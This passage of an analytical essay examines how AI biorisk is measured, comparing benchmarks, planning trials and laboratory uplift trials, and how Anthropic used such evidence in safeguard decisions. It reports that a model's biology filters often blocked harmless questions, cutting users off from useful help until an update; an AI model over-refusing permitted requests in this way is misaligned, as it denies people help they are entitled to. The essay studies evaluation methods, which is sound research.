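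The comparison with weapons is loose. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, and they counted output from people who already knew how to program. An attacker needs to finish only one project, and a biosecurity trial tests whether a novice can finish one at all.

### How gains combine along a chain

It would be wrong to conclude from software that gains always shrink on the way to the final outcome. Suppose that a project has five steps, that a person has a 40 per cent chance of passing each, and that AI raises every chance to 52 per cent. That is a 1.3-fold gain on each step. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success rises from 1.0 to 3.8 per cent:

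1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7

A trial of one step would show a modest gain at best. It would need about 270 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 52 per cent. A trial the size of Active Site's would therefore probably show no significant difference, even though the model would have nearly quadrupled the number of people who finish all the steps.

Now suppose that AI raises the chance of passing one step from 10 to 50 per cent, but that another step remains impossible. The gain on the tested step is fivefold, and the overall chance is still zero:

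0.5 × 0 = 0

A trial of the first step would produce an alarming result even though nobody can complete the project. A result from one step can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and that result alone isn't enough to tell which.

The 3.7-fold figure also depends on the steps being independent. If the same capable people pass every step and everyone else fails them all, AI raises the share who finish from 40 to 52 per cent, which is only a 1.3-fold gain. Participants in Active Site's trial who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others, so the overall gain is probably somewhere between 1.3-fold and 3.7-fold. In software, the rate of progress from one stage to the next even fell by more than half, because programmers with AI made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases.

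### Do the proxies agree?

Researchers can still compare proxies with one another. Cronbach and Meehl recommended a similar approach for psychological tests that have no trustworthy criterion. Sound measures of the same ability should give compatible results.

Such a comparison is possible for AI models from 2025, because researchers tested them in four ways. The first row shows the virology benchmark on which, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in their own specialities. The other rows give the results of the question-set study by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's planning trial of May 2025 and Active Site's laboratory trial.

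| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Models | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology benchmark | 22.1% (experts) | 43.8% (o3 alone) | 2.0 | o3 | No user |
| Biology question sets | About 5% | About 17% | 3.4 | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on the longest task |
| Written weapons plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 people per group, up to two days |
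| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | A changing set from three developers | 153 novices, up to 156 hours over eight weeks |

The ratios alone don't show that AI's advantage disappears when people have to do physical work, because the rows also differ in several other ways. Hong and colleagues do, however, see a gap between benchmarks and usefulness to novices in the laboratory.

The models are probably the smallest problem because the same few appear throughout, although participants did not use them equally. Everyone in the planning trial's Opus 4 group had that model without safeguards, whereas only 11 per cent of participants in the question-set study used it. The participants differed more than the models did. Some of those answering biology questions had backgrounds in English or philosophy, while half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields and might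 have needed less help.

The difference in time allowed may matter most. Someone with 90 minutes to answer a question gains a lot from a tool that answers at once. Over eight weeks, people without AI can watch videos, make mistakes and try again, so AI's advantage might shrink even if the work involved no manual skill. Scoring also differed, since graders gave partial credit for written plans, but a laboratory participant who completed two of the three core tasks counted as a failure.

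Chance could also explain part of the gap. The confidence interval for the laboratory ratio is wide enough to include the planning trial's 2.5. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the laboratory and the question sets. Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted from odds to the same kind of ratio, is roughly 2.4 to 5.3. If both studies were estimating the same ratio, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2 per cent of the time. But there is no reason the ratios should be equal, even if each study measured its own outcome perfectly, because answering a question and completing a chain of tasks are different achievements.

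Researchers could make a better comparison by giving the same people a written test, a planning task and laboratory work, with AI access assigned at random. They could then see whether people who wrote good plans also succeeded in the laboratory, and whether AI improved planning and laboratory work by similar amounts. A commenter on SecureBio's essay suggested a cheaper check on planning trials, in which participants would write a protocol with or without AI and a trusted practitioner would then try it in a laboratory. With harmless protocols, this would show whether graders can recognise a plan that works.

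Agreement among the four measures in the table would still be weaker evidence than it seemed. None of them includes obtaining materials in secret or releasing anything, so they could all be wrong about an attack for the same reason.

### SecureBio's ranking and "correlates of uplift"

In response to the complaint that benchmarks lack construct validity, SecureBio ranks evidence in four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, "evals" (any test of a model's abilities that takes place on a computer, including benchmarks), real-world uplift studies, and actual attacks or near misses. SecureBio doesn't give demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a chatbot, their own tier because it regards them as a way to present evidence.

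The essay concedes that answers may leak into a model's training data, that developers may tune a model to a test, and that the link between scores and potential for harm is "poorly understood". It defends benchmarks mainly on cost. Building one costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large uplift study, and rerunning it on a new model costs a fraction of that. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube experiments in drug development, which are cheaper than trials in patients but less conclusive. SecureBio helped build several of the benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but the difference in cost is real.

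The ranking is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a study's tier does not determine its quality. SecureBio calls small laboratory studies hardly better than anecdotes and thinks only Active Site's trial has been large enough.

SecureBio's most promising proposal is to connect the middle two tiers by finding "correlates of uplift". The term comes from vaccine research, where a "correlate of protection" is an easily measured quantity, such as an antibody level, that predicts whether a vaccine will prevent disease. Researchers would run a large laboratory trial, record how participants used AI and identify where its advice helped or misled them. They would then find or write benchmark questions that test the same points, and check whether models that did better on the questions had also given people more help in the trial. If so, the benchmark could be used to estimate uplift cheaply for each new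 model.

Rodriguez and colleagues traced failures in Active Site's cloning task to wrong advice, but nobody has yet measured whether people who get better advice succeed more often.

Researchers would need results from many models to establish a correlate, and Active Site's trial provides little more than one data point. Its participants could switch between models, so it did not measure the uplift from each one separately. A future trial could assign people to different models at random. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, says that adding a model to an existing trial is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed, though each group would still need enough participants to give a precise result. He would like trials perhaps twice a year to help validate the benchmarks developers run in between. At that rate, researchers would have about six comparisons after three years. New kinds of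 model might weaken the correlation in the meantime, as torcetrapib weakened the one between cholesterol and heart disease.

The vaccine analogy is also imperfect because researchers check antibody levels against real infections, but they could check a correlate of uplift only against a laboratory trial, which is itself a surrogate. The proposal could establish that a benchmark predicts success at harmless laboratory tasks, but the link from those tasks to an attack would still rest on argument.

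### Does the objection prove too much?

Rejecting these measures as evidence about attacks because nobody can validate them against one would arguably mean rejecting all evidence about events that have not happened yet. Engineers estimate the chance of a rare reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and few people think they should wait for more accidents. SecureBio similarly argues that people who dismiss benchmarks wholesale are demanding evidence of a quality that the field cannot produce as fast as companies release models.

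The reply succeeds against the sweeping version of the objection, because Prentice's conditions are for replacing the true outcome, and a measure can be useful evidence without meeting them. Prentice himself wrote that tumour response is a valuable part of comparing cancer therapies, whether or not it satisfies his condition for a surrogate of survival.

Evidence only has to be more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that a model greatly increases the risk of an attack. A trial result that is three times as likely if the claim is true should raise that to 25 per cent:

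(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

If the result were 30 times as likely, the figure would rise to 77 per cent. People need validation to know which of these multipliers to use. Without it, they have to rely on judgement, and two sensible people can disagree about how far the same trial should change their minds.

But reactor engineers can run pumps until they break, and they have well-tested physics to explain how one failure leads to another. Biosecurity researchers can test some steps with harmless materials, but not the release of a weapon. They also have no accepted theory of how success at one step affects the next, and the software study shows how badly a simple guess can go wrong. A more careful critic can therefore accept that uplift trials are evidence, without ruling out evidence about unseen events in general, and still insist that people's confidence should depend on how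 many of the steps somebody has checked.

### What the laboratory result added

Forecasts made before Active Site's results came out show how much a closer proxy can add to what people already believe. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters could already have known that models were beating experts on biology benchmarks. The table gives the median forecasts.

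| Who made the forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' forecasts were too high mainly because they overestimated novices in general. They expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the others did. Their median forecasts imply a 1.3-fold gain, compared with 2.25-fold for the whole sample, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals expected.

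The trial was too small to measure the uplift ratio precisely but large enough to contradict the main forecast. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 per cent, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the control group fit the results better. If the true rate had been 12 per cent, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9 per cent. The forecasters' clearest mistake was therefore about people with AI, whose performance they would have had to infer from benchmarks and general knowledge.

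A surprising result is not necessarily relevant to attacks, since people can also be surprised by a measurement unrelated to the danger. Its relevance depends on whether the forecasters had reason to think the laboratory tasks were connected to the danger. They believed the tasks were, and they said in advance how different results would change their risk estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would be 1.3 per cent if a future trial found that half the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 0.3 per cent if only one in 20 did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success would thus raise their estimate about fourfold.

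When 65 of the forecasters learned the actual result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They lowered their estimates of whether novices could build a virus by more, which is sensible because that question is closer to what the trial measured, but their estimates are still opinion. Nobody can score the outbreak forecasts as Parry and colleagues scored the trial forecasts, because annual risks of 0.3 and 0.2 per cent imply one outbreak every 330 or 500 years.

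Forecasts of future trials are easier to check. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much the models' advice on cloning had improved. In a group of 77, 7 per cent is five or six people. If 15 succeeded in the 2026 repeat, the forecasters would have underestimated AI after overestimating it in the first trial.

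## What can a trial justify in a decision about releasing a model?

A trial that is too crude to measure the risk may still be good enough for a company to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. That decision is less fine-grained than a forecast, which can move by a fraction of a percentage point.

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), Michael Kane, a researcher in educational measurement, described the interpretation of a test score as an argument that leads from the score to a statement or an action. Investigators validate the interpretation by checking whether the argument is plausible. Kane set out this approach at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). On this view, a test has no validity of its own, because people can draw both good and bad conclusions from the same score. For example, a school eye test can justify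 sending a child to an optician but not prescribing glasses.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides the argument into four inferences. The table applies them to Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4.

| Inference | Claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect how good each plan is | The rubric may reward detail more than workability |
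| Generalisation | Other graders and similar planning tasks would give similar scores | The groups had 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic published no figures on agreement between graders |
| Extrapolation | People who write better plans are closer to obtaining a weapon | Nobody has tested the link |
| Implications | The scores justify stricter safeguards | The answer depends on what each kind of mistake would cost |

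The doubt about extrapolation means that the trial cannot support a claim that Opus 4 makes attackers 2.5 times as dangerous. It is a much weaker objection to adding safeguards until somebody shows that they are unnecessary.

### Showing that a danger exists

To show that a model is dangerous, researchers need a task so close to the real one that people who complete it would face few further obstacles. The participants must be no more capable than the attackers in question, and attackers must be able to get the same help. Most trials use a model without safeguards, so a positive result applies to people who steal the model or get past its safeguards. It provides little evidence about what ordinary customers could do.

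No published trial meets all these conditions. Zhang and colleagues found a large and statistically clear effect, but they measured answers to biology questions. In Anthropic's protocol trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model did significantly better than the control group, but even the best protocols contained two fatal errors. A laboratory trial would come closer to meeting the conditions if novices with AI regularly completed a series of connected tasks that the control group could not. For now, trials can support the narrower claim that AI makes a particular step easier, such as finding and combining published information.

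### Ruling a danger out

Ruling out a danger requires a task that is easier than the real thing but that every attacker would have to manage. Someone who cannot swim a length of a pool will not swim the English Channel, but a strong swimmer may also fail to cross the Channel. Failure at a task hard enough to demonstrate danger is therefore usually weak evidence of safety.

The participants also have to be at least as able, persistent and experienced with AI as the attackers, and the task has to cover every serious route to harm. Anthropic's protocol trials come close to meeting the ability condition when the concern is novices, since a novice is unlikely to succeed where biologists with PhDs fail. But in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used such a trial to assess a different danger, that a model might help well-resourced groups develop new weapons. The participants made far more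 critical errors than Anthropic required to rule this out, but individuals working for 16 hours are a weak stand-in for a team with money, specialists and months to work.

Even a well-matched trial may not provide enough reassurance to drop a safeguard. Suppose that safeguards cost one unit, that a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm without them, and that they prevent half of it. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

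q × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1

which is true whenever q is above 0.2 per cent. Now suppose that the company starts with a q of 10 per cent and runs a trial that finds no significant effect. If a harmless model would give that result 95 per cent of the time, the new value of q depends on the trial's power.

| Chance of detecting the danger if it exists | Probability of danger after a non-significant result |
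|---|---|
| 36% | 7.0% |
| 73% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the Active Site trial's power to detect odds ratios of 2 and 3. In all three cases the company should keep the safeguards. Removing them would require a trial with about 98 per cent power, and that figure assumes the task matches the danger perfectly. The costs are invented, and smaller harms or more expensive safeguards would lower the required power. But when the possible harm is enormous, a company can reasonably act on a small probability of it that no affordable trial could eliminate.

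### Comparing models

Trials are better suited to comparing one model with another. If two groups do the same task under the same conditions, a strict grader or an oddly weighted rubric affects both. In the notation used earlier, the difference in real ability between people using models A and B is

D_A − D_B = a(Y_A − Y_B) + (R_A − R_B)

Researchers can say which model is more dangerous without knowing the value of *a*. They need only assume that *a* is positive, so that better results mean more real ability, and that unmeasured differences in *R* do not outweigh the measured ones.

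Anthropic's May 2025 trial came fairly close to this, because people using Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 wrote the same kind of plan and were compared with the same control group. Its later comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 was weaker because the participants had different numbers of days to work. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it reserved its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it had to decide whether the basic safeguards were enough. It applied stricter safeguards to any model that automated tests showed to be about as capable as Opus 4 or better. But in April it ran uplift trials on Mythos Preview, its new frontier model, and by September it was treating models that do not push the frontier as the ones that might not need a trial.

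However, a ranking cannot show whether a model is safe. Sonnet 4 scored lower than Opus 4, but both could be dangerous, or neither. The choice of baseline also matters. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with 2023 tools. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem, but it does not show how much another release would add to what people can already do with available models.

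### Estimating the size of the risk

Putting a number on the risk requires far more than a trial can supply. In simplified form, the number of additional successful attacks each year is

N × g × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of people who attempt one, g is the share who get the model's full help despite its safeguards, and p₁ and p₀ are their chances of complete success with and without that help. A trial provides evidence about part of p₁ − p₀. If reasonable people put N anywhere from 1 to 100 and g anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, their answers can differ by a factor of 5,000 before they disagree about the trial at all.

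History gives little evidence about whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from carrying out biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), pointed out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks, compared with a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks.

The value of g depends on how a company runs its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic left contractors' conversations without bioweapon filters for eleven months, until April 2026. No uplift trial would have revealed the gap, because trials test what a model can do, not whether its filters are on.

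Anthropic gives its own risk estimates in words rather than numbers. In February it called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", a judgement that relied heavily on its safeguards.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic used its evidence for a modest purpose. *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) says the company must apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do without the stricter safeguards. Those safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combine filters against weapons-related help with stronger protection against theft of the model.

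Opus 4 scored below the trial's limit for acceptable risk but close to it, and it clearly outperformed the previous model on other tests. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the risk was "close enough that we can't rule it out", though the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. TIME also reported that Anthropic could relax the stricter safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

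The trial was adequate for this use because Anthropic only had to assume that a large improvement in plans made it unsafe to treat the model as harmless. It did not have to assume that a better plan makes an attack proportionally more likely. The decision also depended on having safeguards ready. Anthropic had begun preparing them when its best model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require them.

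Nine months later, Anthropic's risk report presented the same trial as evidence about Opus 4.6, with a note that the figures came from Opus 4. This is a reasonable argument for caution, because if the company could not rule out the danger with the older model, it could hardly do so with a more capable one. But the uplift ratio of 2.53 was measured with Opus 4, and a reader who skipped the note could easily think it was measured with Opus 4.6.

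### Can a model replace a scarce expert?

Anthropic already treated its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so further trials of that ability could change little. In 2026 it shifted its attention to its second threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons.

In April, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already qualified, because they made such teams more productive. It said it meant a much larger change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. By September, the threshold covered models that could stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise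 have to recruit.

The new definition is clearer, and Anthropic was open about the change. But a company that decides what its threshold means after testing a model can more easily conclude that the model falls below it. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card called the decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, although the model did well on most of the automated tests. In one, it had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform in an unnamed experiment and then design better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of this group on prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. It also passed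 Anthropic's threshold for notable performance on two long virology tasks and on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

The evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold came mainly from people who had worked with it. Anthropic reports that biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and that no expert has yet given any model a 4. The company's STEM fellows also tried to design a new or enhanced agent. Mythos 5.1 contributed substantially to the designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows had needed their own expertise to ask the model useful questions.

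Anthropic identified four disqualifying weaknesses. The model rarely produced original ideas, built on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it, sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found, and gave unhedged estimates and plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Better prompting and software reduced these problems but did not remove the gaps in ideas and knowledge. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version its testers used, which lacked safeguards, than in the version it released, and this slightly lowered its confidence.

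These findings address the question about scarce experts more directly than a novice trial could. But they are opinions about the model's contribution, and there was no comparison group working without it. The outside reviewers on the forum LessWrong accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought this kind of evaluation would be too shallow for more powerful models. They were right to ask for more experts. If one expert in five would give a model the top rating, a panel of nine would include none of them about 13 per cent of the time, whereas a panel of 30 would almost always include at least one.

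The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability, since they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They noted that Anthropic had let outsiders test the model for other dangers but had disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. They asked for an independent assessment with access to the unpublished data. This would show whether people without a stake in the release reach the same judgements as the experts, though those judgements would still be subjective.

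*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, argues that a company needs evidence of nearly complete weapons development to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold like CB-2, but evidence of only one missing step to conclude that it has not. Since nobody can test the whole process, the evidence will tend to favour "not crossed", even if everyone acts in good faith. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels tied to things that trials can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how much correction the model needs. Companies would commit to these levels and the safeguards they trigger before seeing any results.

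This would let a company act on a result without first arguing about what it means for real attacks, the step Kane calls extrapolation. Somebody would still have to make that argument when choosing the levels, but without knowing which models they would restrict. Anthropic did apply extra safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 despite its verdicts, though the essay's objection is that such measures remain at the company's discretion.

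### Why results expire

The Active Site trial started in June 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Participants started with Opus 4, but by the time the results appeared, Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6. Righetti counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. He writes for METR that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so an eight-week trial cannot fit into that gap even with participants already recruited.

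A trial of Mythos Preview on Active Site's schedule would have reported its results after Anthropic had released four more models. The system card for Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, and Anthropic then published cards for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Not every release needs a new trial, since Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was more capable overall than its best existing model.

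A trial that finds no dangerous uplift goes out of date sooner than one that does. If people gain a dangerous ability from one model, they will probably gain at least as much from a better one, so the warning still applies. If they gain nothing, the next model may still help them. The control group's results can stay useful for longer because novices' ability to work without AI changes slowly, but only while working without AI is still the right comparison.

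Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, on a schedule separate from releases, and relying on benchmarks in between. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial reveals a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) people have already downloaded. He also would not rely on this schedule if a few months of elevated risk would be intolerable.

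Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a complicated study, is a bigger obstacle to running trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of building two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but models often beat them within months, and the benchmarks can then no longer help to rule out a danger. He suggests that companies pool their funding or that government AI safety institutes run the trials.

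Developers could run many more human uplift trials. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with running one, although OpenAI and Meta had reported trials of older models.

### Acting before the evidence is good

Righetti describes trials as perhaps "first among equals". They may understate what practised users with better tools could do, so he wants policymakers to consider all the available evidence, researchers to publish their methods in full, and forecasters to record their predictions before the results come in.

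He also separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for an alarming trial result before building safeguards would have to delay its release or release the model with untested ones.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives a related reason not to wait. In cybersecurity, the warning signs were relatively clear before models acquired serious offensive abilities. Biological abilities are harder to observe and measure, so SecureBio thinks improvising a response would be far more dangerous. A company that waits for better evidence before deciding on safeguards is in practice choosing to go without them until then.

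However, precaution also has drawbacks. Fable 5 switches to a less capable model when its filters detect a risky biology question, but the filters often caught harmless questions too, so many people lost useful help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85 per cent in testing, which let users get more help with things like understanding symptoms or laboratory results. The update supports Righetti's point that companies improve safeguards by using them, but it also means that "we cannot rule it out" should not justify every restriction indefinitely.

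Urgency does not make weak evidence stronger, and weak evidence can mislead in either direction when people present it as a measurement of risk. An alarming uplift ratio may lead readers to think an attack is likely, and a null result may give them the false sense of security that Brent and McKelvey warn about. Kaplan avoided this in 2025 by giving uncertainty as the reason for the safeguards. After a planning trial today, a company could likewise report that nobody produced a workable plan in 16 hours, but that it is keeping the stricter safeguards because it does not know what the same people could do in a year.
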